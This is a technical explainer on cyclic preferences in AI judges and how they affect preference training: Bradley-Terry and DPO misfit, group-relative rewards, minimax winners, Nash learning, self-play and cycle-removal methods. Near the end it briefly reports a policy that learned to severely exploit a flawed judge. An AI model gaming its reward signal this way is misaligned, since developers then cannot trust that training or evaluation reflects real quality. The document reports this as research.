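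That example is a cycle, but the overall test checks for strong stochastic transitivity rather than counting cycles. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, strong transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C 70%, the strong version fails even though the ranking is clear. For JEV, the weak version held in 98.4% of triples and the strong version in only 80.2%. *JEV versus LLMs* contrasts JEV with language models, so the exact figures may not carry over to them.

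Chawla and colleagues have therefore ruled out a simple form of the random-error explanation, including the version with the same *p* for every pair. But a judge with one true ranking could still fail their test if some pairs were harder to compare for reasons unrelated to the gap in quality.

They propose instead that each model behaves as if it had several rankings, and they fitted a statistical model of such mixtures. In many cases it predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. But in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture was essentially a single ranking, so a mixture can't explain the significant violations that the test had found there too.

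A stable pattern of inconsistent choices can reflect poor knowledge as well as a reasonable conflict between values. Cities, for example, have one true order by population, yet the fit for OLMo 3 7B gave the equivalent of almost five equally common rankings. On half-lives, which also have a correct order, the fit for Qwen 2.5 14B gave more than four. A developer therefore can't assume that a cycle is worth preserving just because it recurs when the comparisons are repeated.

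In training, a judge compares several answers by one model to the same request, and none of these tests used such answers. Zhang and colleagues came closest, and they still found cycles after averaging five queries per comparison. This is good evidence against random error where the judge's preferences were strong, but five queries are too few to tell whether random error explains the cycles among close pairs.

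Repeating the comparisons also can't show what causes a stable cycle. Pokharel and colleagues point out that a procedure can give the same result on every run while its pairwise verdicts contain a fixed set of arbitrary cycles. To distinguish arbitrary cycles from real trade-offs, a researcher could reword the responses without changing their substance. This should remove a cycle that depends on an irrelevant phrase, but not one that comes from trade-offs among accuracy, clarity and completeness. The researcher could also have the judge rank the responses on each criterion separately and check whether those rankings predict the cycle's direction.

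## Which way does training go when the judge's preferences form a cycle?

Training on a preference cycle can favour any response in it, depending on which pairs of responses the developer compares and how often. The direction of training can therefore change even if the judge's preferences stay the same.

### Why no scores can fit a cycle

Three scores cannot reproduce a cycle, which would require *a* > *b*, *b* > *c* and *c* > *a*. The first two inequalities give *a* > *c*, which contradicts the third.

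A bigger reward model doesn't solve this problem. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why by adding up the log-odds around a triangle of responses. In the Bradley-Terry model, each log-odds is the difference between two responses' scores, so the sum (*a* − *b*) + (*b* − *c*) + (*c* − *a*) is always zero. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time, then each log-odds is ln 4, or about 1.39. The total is about 4.16, so no set of scores can reproduce the judge's preferences.

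Wills and colleagues prove that if the total isn't zero, some error remains however large the model is. Their proof requires bounded scores and preferences that stay clear of 0% and 100%, so it doesn't cover a judge that always gives the same verdict on a given pair. The contradiction between the inequalities applies to that judge too.

In the 80% cycle, the remaining error is large. The training loss is the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual winner). A model that could predict 80% for each of the three preferences would reach a loss of 0.50. If each pair is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry model can't get below 0.69, the loss from predicting 50% every time.

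In larger groups of responses, the scores have more ways to misfit the win probabilities. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) explains that *n* responses have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 separate win probabilities, but their scores have only *n* − 1 independent gaps. A group of 16 has 120 probabilities and 15 gaps.

### The most frequent comparisons set the direction

Suppose a developer fits a Bradley-Terry model to the 80% cycle, with 100 comparisons of each pair. Every response wins 100 of its 200 comparisons, so the best-fitting strengths are equal and the reward doesn't favor any response.

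Now suppose the developer has 100 comparisons of A with B, 100 of B with C, but only 10 of C with A. A has 82 wins and 28 losses, B has 100 of each, and C has 28 wins and 82 losses. At the best fit, the model's expected number of wins for each response equals the actual number. By symmetry, the gap *d* between A and B is the same as the gap between B and C, so A's wins give

100 / (1 + exp(−*d*)) + 10 / (1 + exp(−2*d*)) = 82.

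The solution is *d* ≈ 1.0. The model therefore ranks the responses A, B, C and predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, although the judge prefers C 80% of the time. Making a different pair rare puts a different response on top:

| Pair with only 10 comparisons | Fitted ranking | Model's prediction for that pair | Judge's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and A | A, B, C | A wins 88% | C wins 80% |
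| A and B | B, C, A | B wins 88% | A wins 80% |
| B and C | C, A, B | C wins 88% | B wins 80% |

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains that fitting the model minimises the average divergence between its probabilities and the judge's, weighted by how often each pair appears, so rare pairs affect the fit less. In the example, the model is off by about 7 percentage points on each common pair and by 68 points on the rare one.

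They also show that more data doesn't fix the misfit. They generated one set of comparisons that a Bradley-Terry model could reproduce and another that it couldn't, with the same best-fitting scores for both. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the second. The model's scores approached the best-fitting ones in both cases, but on the second set even those misstated the preferences.

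If the judge's preferences fitted the Bradley-Terry model, the mix of pairs wouldn't affect the rewards, given enough data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the preferences don't fit, the rewards depend on which responses the developer samples.

An uneven mix can arise without any mistake by the developer. Suppose the policy writes B ten times as often as A or C, and the developer draws pairs at random from its responses. The pairs A–B and B–C will appear ten times as often as C–A, as in the example. Munos and colleagues show that the fitted model reproduces each response's average win rate against the sampled responses, which here is 72.5% for A, 50% for B and 27.5% for C. The reward favours A because A beats B, the response the policy writes most often.

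Small changes in the preferences themselves can also reverse the direction of training. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three groups of people each have one firm preference and are indifferent between the other pairs. The first group prefers Y to X, the second prefers X to Z, and the third prefers Z to Y. When the groups are equal in size, the majority preferences form a balanced cycle. If the first group is slightly smaller than the other two, X gets the highest reward, and if it is slightly larger, Y does. A policy that only maximised reward would switch completely from one to the other. With a KL penalty, a tiny difference in reward changes the policy only slightly.

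### The same problem in DPO

A DPO policy's implied reward is also one number per response, so the reward differences around a triangle of responses still add up to zero. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives guarantees for preference training even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, but it also assumes one score per response and notes that no such score can fully capture a cycle.

On the unbalanced data, DPO would learn the same gap of 1.0 between A and B. At the optimum, this gap multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by exp(1.0/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. At a common setting of β = 0.1, that factor is more than 20,000. Even if the reference model wrote B ten times as often as A, the fully trained policy would write A more than 99.9% of the time. The judge would still prefer C to A in 80% of comparisons. Real training usually stops well short of the optimum, but it moves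 the policy in the same direction.

According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), DPO moves probability towards responses that are chosen more often than they are rejected, whether or not the Bradley-Terry model holds. In the example, A is chosen 82 times and rejected 28 times, while C is chosen 28 times and rejected 82 times, which suggests that training will favour A over C. Both responses in a pair can still become less likely, as Wills and colleagues point out, while the ratio between them shifts towards the preferred one.

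Many developers keep only one pair of responses per prompt. For their DPO baselines, Liu and colleagues generated 16 responses to each prompt and trained on the best and the worst. A single pair can't contain a cycle, so the training data look consistent even if the judge's preferences aren't. If a developer picks the response with the most wins, responses that form a cycle at the top may tie for first place. An arbitrary tie-break then determines which one DPO trains the model to favour.

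### One wrong verdict in group-relative training

In group-relative training, a single wrong verdict can make training reinforce a response it should discourage. Suppose four responses, from best to worst, are A, B, C and D. If the judge makes no errors, their win rates are 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives rewards of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

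If the judge wrongly prefers C to A, then A, B and C each have two wins and form a cycle. Each gets a reward of 0.58, and D gets −1.73. Training now makes C more likely instead of less likely. It also lowers D's probability more, even though the judge's verdicts on D haven't changed.

Liu and colleagues describe the effect of cycles on win rates as uninformative ties, but in this case the tie favors C by lifting it above the group's average. If the judge really does prefer C to A, equal rewards for all three are a fair summary of its preferences.

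The table shows what each possible single error does to the rewards:

| Wrong verdict | Cycle? | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| B over A | No | 0.45 | 1.34 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| C over B | No | 1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | −1.34 |
| D over C | No | 1.34 | 0.45 | −1.34 | −0.45 |
| C over A | Yes | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| D over B | Yes | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
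| D over A | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Misordering two neighbouring responses doesn't create a cycle. Yet one such error, preferring C to B, is the only single error that reverses the direction of training for two responses, discouraging B and reinforcing C. The most extreme error, preferring D to A, creates cycles but doesn't reverse the direction for any response. A developer therefore can't judge how much training is harmed by checking whether there is a cycle.

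Dividing by the standard deviation can also hide how contradictory a group is. Suppose eight responses have as many cyclic triples as possible, 20 out of 56. Four responses then have four wins each and the other four have three. The two sets' win rates differ by only one comparison in seven, but after the division their rewards are +1 and −1. Ignoring sign, the average reward is 1.00, compared with 0.87 for eight responses with a perfectly consistent ranking.

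If every response has the same number of wins, as in the example of the three answers about the sky, the standard deviation is zero. Liu and colleagues add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, so all the rewards are zero and the prompt affects the policy only through any KL penalty.

### Training against a fixed opponent

A developer can avoid fitting scores to the whole cycle by training the policy to beat one fixed opponent, as identity preference optimisation (IPO) does. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives IPO's objective as the policy's probability of beating that opponent, minus a KL penalty.

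This objective always has an optimum because, once the opponent is fixed, each response has a single win rate against it, which works like an ordinary reward. Zhang and colleagues say the approach sidesteps intransitivity, since it reduces the problem to standard reinforcement learning.

The choice of opponent then decides which response is best. In the same 80% cycle, the win rates are:

| Opponent writes | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Best response |
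|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 20% | 80% | C |
| Always B | 80% | 50% | 20% | A |
| Always C | 20% | 80% | 50% | B |
| A 40%, B 30%, C 30% | 50% | 47% | 53% | C |
| Each equally often | 50% | 50% | 50% | None |

A slight change in how often the opponent writes each response is enough to give training a direction where it had none. How far the policy moves depends on the KL penalty. Suppose the reference model writes all three responses equally often and β is 0.1. The optimal policy then writes C 95% of the time against an opponent that always writes A, but only 44% of the time against the 40/30/30 mixture.

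The policy trained against A beats A in almost 80% of comparisons, so it would look successful on a leaderboard that used A as its baseline. But it would lose to B in almost 80% of comparisons. A developer should therefore test the trained model against opponents that were not used in training.

In the pivot method, A gets the highest reward if B is the pivot, and C does if A is the pivot. Choosing the pivot at random balances this out over many groups, but not within a single group. When the judge compares all the responses in a group with one another, each response's opponents come from the policy and change during training.

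Maximizing scores and maximizing win rates can also favor different policies when there is no cycle. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses that have Bradley-Terry scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, where the judge's preferences fit the model perfectly. Suppose a policy must write the first response twice as often as the second. It can mix those two, for an average score of 0.73, or always write the third, for 0.69. The mixture has the higher average score, but the third response beats it 50.5% of the time. A KL penalty can restrict the policy in a similar but softer way, so a change in training direction after switching from scores to win rates doesn't prove that there is a cycle.

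### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a remainder

Most cycles aren't as symmetrical as the 80% example. Suppose the judge prefers A to B 90% of the time, B to C 80% and C to A 60%. These preferences form a cycle, but A beats B by a wide margin and loses to C narrowly, so there is some reason to rank A first.

HodgeRank, a ranking method from 2011, separates the two patterns. It finds the scores whose differences best fit the judge's log-odds, measured by squared error, and treats what is left over as the cyclic remainder. With three responses and equal numbers of comparisons, the remainder for each pair is a third of the sum of the log-odds around the triangle.

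| Preference | Judge | Log-odds | Ranking part | Remainder | Prediction from the ranking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 2.20 | 0.87 | 1.33 | 70% |
| B over C | 80% | 1.39 | 0.06 | 1.33 | 51% |
| C over A | 60% | 0.41 | −0.92 | 1.33 | 28% |

The ranking part adds up to zero around the loop, apart from rounding, so scores can reproduce it exactly. The remainder is a pure cycle, in which each response has one win and one equal loss that average to zero.

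Dropping the remainder leaves a usable ranking of A, B, C, but it reverses the judge's preference for C over A. It also reduces a clear preference for B over C to almost nothing. In the 80% cycle, the ranking part is zero, so dropping the remainder discards all of the judge's preferences.

A Bradley-Terry fit also discards the cyclic part, but slightly differently, because it fits win probabilities instead of log-odds. For the preferences in the table, it gives the same order with gaps of 0.55 and 0.14 instead of 0.87 and 0.06.

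If the remainder consists of random errors, dropping it is useful. Suppose one verdict's log-odds are wrong and the developer compares every pair equally often. With three responses, the fitted gap between the two responses in that pair shifts by two thirds of the error. With 16 responses, it shifts by only an eighth of the error, because each score also depends on 14 other comparisons. But dropping the remainder never removes the whole error, and it discards any real trade-offs the judge made.

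A remainder, like a positive SNTD, can occur without a cycle, because the log-odds of transitive preferences don't always add up.

The split also depends on how much weight each response gets. Huang and colleagues prove that the split is unique when the weighting is uniform. Wills and colleagues instead score each response by its average log-odds against responses drawn from the sampling distribution. Suppose B appears in that distribution ten times as often as A or C. The 80% cycle then gives A a score of 1.04, B a score of 0 and C a score of −1.04. Measured by squared size, 64% of the judge's preferences count as a ranking, compared with none when the three responses are equally common.

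This makes it risky to look for faulty verdicts by checking which ones disagree most with a fitted model. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) warns that a fitted Bradley-Terry model is a distorted baseline for measuring intransitivity. In the unbalanced example, the judge holds all three preferences equally strongly, but its preference for C over A looks like the obvious mistake because the model gives it only a 12% chance. That chance is lower than for the other two preferences only because the developer compared C and A less often.

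## Can training settle when no response beats all the others?

Training can settle on a mixture of responses instead of a single best one, depending on how the developer updates the policy. A policy trained only to beat its latest version can circle around the mixture without ever reaching it.

### Training against the latest version

A fixed opponent gives training a fixed target. If the opponent is the policy's own latest version, the target moves with every update.

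Take the cycle in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. Suppose the policy writes A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. If a response that meets a copy of itself scores half a win, C's expected win rate is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.56.

The same sum gives 0.53 for A and 0.41 for B. C is the rarest response but grows fastest, because it beats A, the most common one. Once C is common, B starts to grow, because B beats C.

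A standard way to model this is the multiplicative update, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(η × win rate) and rescales the results to add up to one. The number η is the step size. The update gives the best policy against the latest version, with a KL penalty of weight 1/η for moving away from that version. With η = 5, which corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.2, the policy develops like this:

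| Round | Current policy (A, B, C) | Average of all policies so far (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 30%, 20% | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| 1 | 56%, 18%, 26% | 53%, 24%, 23% |
| 4 | 10%, 15%, 75% | 38%, 17%, 46% |
| 8 | 8%, 89%, 3% | 23%, 40%, 37% |
| 12 | 96%, 3%, 1% | 37%, 38%, 26% |

The lead passes from A to C to B and back to A, and grows each time. A developer who stopped after round 12 would have a policy that almost always writes A, and an opponent that always wrote C would beat it 78% of the time. No opponent would beat the average of the 13 policies more than 54% of the time.

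Rescaling moves the current policy outwards, away from the balanced policy of one third each. The three win rates' differences from 50% always add up to zero, so the multiplication doesn't change the product of the three probabilities. But the new values add up to more than one unless all the win rates are equal, so rescaling shrinks them. The product therefore falls every round, from 0.030 at the start to 0.00025 after round 12. The balanced policy has the highest possible product, 0.037.

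The average behaves differently. In each round, the logarithm of A's probability divided by B's rises by 1.5 × (1 − 3 × C's probability). Adding this up over *T* rounds gives

C's average = 1/3 − (total change in the logarithm) / (4.5 × *T*).

The logarithm rises and falls as the lead changes, but its swings grow more slowly than the number of rounds. C's average therefore approaches one third, as do the other two averages.

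Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. With a step size of η = 1, a policy close to the balanced one takes about 37 rounds to circle it, and its distance from balance grows by about 1.5% per round.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, work out when this kind of training is unstable. They assume that each round trains the policy to its optimum, and that the original reference model writes the three responses equally often. Training then fails to settle if

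α² + *a*²λ² / (3β²) > 1.

Here *a* is the margin of each preference over 50% (0.3 in the example), β is the weight of the KL penalty, and λ is the share of comparison responses that come from the current policy. The rest come from a fixed, balanced source. The parameter α measures how closely the reference model follows the policy, from 0 if the reference model never changes to 1 if the developer replaces it with the latest policy every round.

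At α = 1, as in the table, training is unstable for any step size. A fixed reference model helps but may not be enough. For example, with β = 0.1 and all responses from the current policy, the left side is 3. The developer could stabilise the balanced policy by raising β above about 0.17, or by taking half the comparison responses from the fixed source, which lowers the left side to 0.75.

### The minimax winner

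*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that an optimal policy becomes ill-defined when there is no Condorcet winner, meaning a response that beats all the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that any deterministic target has to break the cycle somewhere. Training can avoid this by targeting a random mixture of responses.

The minimax winner is a policy that wins at least half the time against any opponent. It can mix several responses. It is also called the von Neumann winner or the maximal lottery (*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, 2026).

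A minimax winner always exists if there are finitely many responses. It can be found in a game where two players each choose a policy and the judge compares a response from each. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in such a game, a player who reveals a mixed strategy first can guarantee as much as one who chooses second. The players' win rates add up to one and they have the same options, so each can guarantee a win rate of exactly half. Position bias can break this symmetry, but averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders restores it.

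In the 80% cycle, the minimax winner writes each response a third of the time. If the margins are unequal, each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. Take the earlier example in which the judge prefers A to B 90% of the time, B to C 80% and C to A 60%:

| Response | Margin between the other two | Share in the minimax winner | Average win rate against the other two |
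|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 points (B over C) | 37.5% | 65% |
| B | 10 points (C over A) | 12.5% | 45% |
| C | 40 points (A over B) | 50% | 40% |

Against an opponent that always writes A, the mixture wins 0.375 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 50% of the time. It also wins 50% of the time against an opponent that always writes B or one that always writes C.

C gets the largest share of the mixture, although it has the lowest average win rate and a Bradley-Terry fit would rank it last. No other response beats A, and C beats it only narrowly, so the mixture needs a lot of C to keep an opponent that writes A from winning more than half the time.

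Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, the minimax winner doesn't depend on how often the developer compares each pair, provided there is enough data to estimate every preference. It also responds smoothly to small changes in preferences. In the example from Munos and colleagues with three groups of people, a policy that maximised reward switched from always writing X to always writing Y when the first group grew slightly. When that group grows from 30% to 36% of people and the other two shrink from 35% to 32% each, the minimax winner goes from writing X and Y 35% of the time each and Z 30% to writing X and Y 32% each and Z 36%.

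If there is a Condorcet winner, the minimax winner always writes it. The goal therefore agrees with the obvious answer whenever there is one.

### Policies that cycle without cyclic responses

Munos and colleagues also show that policies can form a cycle even when individual responses don't. Their example uses the same numbers as the earlier example of cycles among score distributions, but here each number is a separate response. The higher number always wins, so the nine responses have a clear order from 1 to 9. One policy picks at random from 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and the third from 3, 5 and 7. The first policy beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each in five of the nine possible pairings.

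A developer who could choose only among the three policies would face a cycle. But a policy that always wrote 9 would beat all three, and training that can shift probability between individual responses would find it. So a judge's preferences among individual responses may be transitive even when three saved versions of a model beat one another in a cycle.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues call their approach Nash learning from human feedback. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own, and in the preference game each player's equilibrium strategy is a minimax winner. The approach first trains a preference model, instead of a reward model, on pairs of responses. A language model can supply the first version of these preferences. The approach then trains the policy towards the equilibrium.

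The game includes a KL penalty for both players:

score = P(policy beats opponent) − β × KL(policy, reference) + β × KL(opponent, reference).

The penalty makes the equilibrium unique. Without it there can be many equilibria. For example, if two responses tie with each other and beat everything else, any mixture of them is a minimax winner. The penalty makes the objective strictly concave, so each opponent has only one best reply. In a game of this kind, every equilibrium policy is a best reply to every other, so a second equilibrium would give the same opponent two best replies, which is impossible.

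The penalty pulls this equilibrium towards the reference model, so it usually differs from the minimax winner. In the cycle with preferences of 90%, 80% and 60%, suppose the reference model writes each response equally often and β is 0.1. At equilibrium, the trained model writes A 48% of the time, B 16% and C 36%. A is the most common response, instead of C as in the minimax winner, and an opponent that always wrote A would beat the trained model 52.7% of the time. A smaller β would bring the equilibrium closer to the minimax winner.

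The training algorithm, Nash-MD, is a form of mirror descent, the family of methods that includes the multiplicative update. Each round has two steps:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference model by multiplying (current probability)^(1 − ηβ) by (reference probability)^(ηβ) and rescaling.
2. Multiply each probability in the mixture by exp(η × win rate against the mixture), and rescale again.

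Munos and colleagues prove that the distance *D* between the equilibrium and the current policy, measured as KL divergence, obeys

new *D* ≤ (1 − ηβ) × old *D* + 2η².

The first term is the pull of the reference model, and the second limits how far the update can push the policy outwards. When η is small, η² is much smaller, so the pull outweighs the push until the policy is close to the equilibrium. If η shrinks on the right schedule, *D* is at most 8/(β²(*T* + 1)) after *T* rounds, so the current policy converges, not just the average. With β = 0.1, the bound guarantees that *D* is below 0.01 only after about 80,000 rounds, although a real run could get there sooner.

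The proof assumes that win rates are known exactly and that each response's probability can be adjusted separately. For language models, Munos and colleagues use an approximation that samples one response from the policy and another from a mixture of the policy and the reference model, formed word by word.

Munos and colleagues tested this version on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 judging the results. The model trained against a mixture with a small weight (0.125) on the reference model beat the one trained purely against itself in 59.2% of comparisons, and the one trained against the fixed reference model in 83.7%. These results are compatible with the theory but don't test it, because they didn't report whether the preference model had cycles or whether the self-trained policy rotated. They also didn't tune each method separately.

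The results contain a cycle among three of the trained models, though the margins are so small that they could easily be due to chance. The model trained with an ordinary reward model beat the self-trained model 51.1% of the time. The self-trained model beat a model built from an average of past versions 51.2% of the time, and the averaged model beat the reward-trained model 51.0% of the time.

### Self-play preference optimisation

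*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) presents a simpler method for seeking the minimax winner, self-play preference optimisation (SPO). The policy produces several responses, the judge compares them, and each response's reward is its win rate against the others.

The game has two players, but SPO trains only one policy. Because the game is symmetric, two players that start with the same policy and update it by the same rule stay identical, so the second copy is unnecessary.

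For language models, SPO's reward is the win rate that developers use in group-relative training, before GRPO rescales it. A developer who rewards win rates within a group is therefore already training the policy against its latest version, and the policy could cycle instead of settling if the judge's preferences are cyclic.

Swamy and colleagues prove SPO's main guarantee, which is that the average of all the policies from the run approaches a minimax winner, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*. They note that a different update rule could make the final policy converge too.

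The researchers tested SPO on two sets of deliberately cyclic preferences. In one, a small neural network chose among three options. They simulated three groups, each with a preference between only two of the options, so that the combined preferences formed a cycle. They varied the group sizes to change the minimax winner, and SPO matched it almost exactly each time. A policy trained with a reward model that they kept updating during the run typically ended up choosing a single option.

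However, Swamy and colleagues report the average choice over all 50 million training steps. A policy that circled the minimax winner until the last step could produce the same average, so the test doesn't show whether the final policy settled.

The other test used a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. A hand-written rule judged pairs of runs by where they ended. A run lost to any run that ended in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and the rule also favoured runs that ended at least 10 units from the centre. No direction is best under this rule, because each one loses to those just ahead of it. The minimax winner should spread its end points evenly around a circle.

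The robot repeatedly swept around the circle during training. Swamy and colleagues present this as a success because the end points matched the expected pattern on average. But the current policy kept rotating, and each version favoured a particular direction and would have lost to a version from slightly later in training.

### Getting the final policy to converge

The average policy is of limited use for language models. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) points out that to use it, a developer would have to store and run every past version of the model. Developers usually release a version from near the end of the training run instead.

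Convergence proofs still often cover the average of the policies produced during training, while developers evaluate the last one. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) proves convergence for the average policy. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), which studies a related kind of self-play, acknowledges this gap in its own guarantee.

The extragradient method in EGPO makes the current policy converge by looking ahead. It takes a trial step, measures win rates against the trial policy, and uses them to update the original policy. When the policy is circling the balance point, the trial policy is slightly further around the circle, so the win rates against it turn the update inwards. In the 80% cycle with η = 1, when the policy is near balance, the ordinary update increases its distance from balance by about 1.5% per round. The extragradient update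 reduces that distance by about 1.5% per round, even without a KL penalty.

In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study a similar method that reuses the win rates from the previous trial step. They prove that the current policy converges to an exact minimax winner, even without a KL penalty. After an initial period of oscillation, the policy's distance from that winner shrinks by at least a constant factor each round.

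The proof requires a minimax winner that gives every possible response some probability. If A, B and C form a cycle and all three beat D, the minimax winner gives D zero probability, and the proof no longer applies. The requirement is unrealistic for a language model because most of the texts a model could write in reply to a prompt are bad answers like D.

In tests on artificial games with 10 or 100 responses, the method came closer to the minimax winner than five alternatives. Three of those alternatives solve a smaller optimisation problem in every round, and they failed to converge even after extensive tuning. The researchers allowed only ten steps for each smaller problem, which may explain the failure. They didn't have the resources to test the method on a language model.

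A running average of past policies can also serve as an anchor. In *GARIP*, Savcı (2026) proves that pulling the policy towards this average can make training converge instead of rotate, if it starts close enough to the equilibrium. His results come from two-player games, and the method had an advantage only in games where ordinary self-play cycles.

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that most of this theory also assumes fixed, known preferences. In real training, the developer estimates win rates from a few noisy verdicts. The noise can keep pushing the policy away from the equilibrium even when the update would otherwise converge.

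### Has a language model rotated because of its judge?

No published training run appears to show a language model rotating among responses because of cycles in its judge's preferences. The robot experiment comes closest, but it used handwritten preferences.

Chen, He and colleagues ran simulations based on human ratings of language model responses, rather than training a model. They took sets of four responses from NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, where people had rated each response on several qualities. For each pair, they picked one quality at random and turned the difference in ratings into a win probability. This produced 118 sets with cyclic preferences. The simulated policies oscillated more when updates were larger or when the reference model followed the policy more closely.

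Choosing a quality at random for each pair can create a cycle even if every rater is consistent, so the researchers go too far when they take their results as evidence that oscillation arises broadly in preferences based on real human feedback. The simulations show how training responds to cycles but don't measure how often people or AI judges produce them.

Rotation may be rare in practice. Strict cycles make up only a few percent of triples in most studies of AI judges, and a KL penalty towards a fixed model dampens rotation. Training may also be too short for a full lap, which takes about 37 rounds at η = 1 and more than 300 at η = 0.1, while a language model may see each prompt only a few times. The policy might then move only part of the way around the circle, and the developer would see an ordinary change in style.

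Rotation could be faster if the cycle involved a general trait, such as length or tone, because every prompt would then push the policy in the same direction. To look for rotation, a developer could save versions of the model throughout a run and have the judge compare them. The developer would also have to check whether particular kinds of response became common and then rare in the order expected from the judge's preferences, because the dice example shows that a cycle among versions isn't enough evidence of rotation.

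### Objections to the minimax winner

Even if training reaches the minimax winner, a developer may not want it, because the policy may answer the same question differently each time and users sometimes need consistent advice. Language models already vary their answers, but the minimax winner can require answers that differ in important ways.

If a cycle comes from a judge's mistake, the mixture includes responses that are simply worse. In the earlier example with four responses, if the judge always wrongly prefers C to A, the minimax winner writes A, B and C a third of the time each. Without the mistake, it would always write A.

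The guarantee also may not matter in practice, because it protects the minimax winner against an opponent that knows its weaknesses, and users aren't trying to beat it. In the cycle with preferences of 90%, 80% and 60%, the minimax winner wins exactly half its comparisons with each response. A policy that always wrote A would beat B 90% of the time and C 40%, an average of 65%. A developer who cares more about typical comparisons than the worst case might reasonably choose A.

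Munos and colleagues defend mixing responses when the cycle comes from groups of people with different preferences, because each group then gets its preferred response some of the time. This argument is weaker for a single AI judge, whose cycles may come from errors instead of real trade-offs.

The minimax winner also reflects the judge's biases. If a judge always prefers the longer response, its preferences are transitive and the minimax winner is the longest response the policy can write. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists reinforcing annotators' biases among the risks of its method.

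*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained smaller judges to imitate a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, and then used them to train policies. A policy trained with a pairwise judge that didn't reason before its verdict learned to severely exploit that judge's flaws. A policy trained with a reasoning judge also scored well with the stronger judge. An algorithm that converges to the minimax winner under a flawed judge's preferences would therefore still produce a flawed policy.

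## Does removing cycles before training help?

Removing cycles may help slightly, but the evidence is weak. In the main test, it raised a trained model's score on Arena-Hard by 1.3 points, but repeated runs of the same method differed by about 1 point. Removing cycles from the data that judges learn from made the judges more consistent but barely changed how often they agreed with people.

### How TCR removes a cycle

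Liu and colleagues call their method topological consensus rewards (TCR). It looks for a ranking that contradicts as few of the judge's verdicts as possible, discards the verdicts that contradict it, and calculates rewards from the rest.

Their example has five responses, and the correct ranking is A, B, C, D, E. The judge gets nine of the ten pairs right but prefers E to B. TCR then works in four steps:

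1. Draw the preference graph, leaving out ties.
2. Build a ranking. A response that none of the others beats goes to the top, and one that beats none of the others goes to the bottom. If there is no such response, the one with the most wins minus losses takes the next place from the top. Repeat with the responses that are left.
3. Drop every verdict in which the lower-ranked response won.
4. Score each response by its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, then normalise the scores within the group as GRPO does.

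In the example, A goes to the top because nothing beats it. Among the other four, B and C have the best records, with two wins and one loss each. If B goes next, then C, D and E follow in that order. Only the verdict for E over B contradicts this ranking, so TCR drops it:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins minus losses, all verdicts | 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Reward from win rates | 1.83 | 0 | 0 | −0.91 | −0.91 |
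| Wins minus losses, without E over B | 4 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Reward from TCR | 1.63 | 0.41 | 0 | −0.82 | −1.22 |
| Reward if the judge had made no error | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1.41 |

TCR restores the correct order and brings the rewards closer to what they should be if the program breaks the tie between B and C by putting B second. If it puts C second, TCR drops the correct verdict for B over C and may keep the wrong one for E over B. An exact search for the best ranking would avoid this, because one ranking contradicts only one verdict and every other ranking contradicts more. Such a search is very slow for large groups, but eight responses have only 40,320 possible rankings, which a computer can check quickly.

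An exact search can't help when a cycle contains only three responses. In the earlier example with four responses, the judge wrongly prefers C to A, so A, B and C form a cycle above D. Dropping any one of the three verdicts breaks the cycle, and nothing in the graph shows which one is wrong:

| Verdict dropped | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (win rates) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
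| C over A (the error) | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0 | −1.60 |
| A over B | 0 | 1.07 | 0.53 | −1.60 |
| B over C | 0.53 | 0 | 1.07 | −1.60 |

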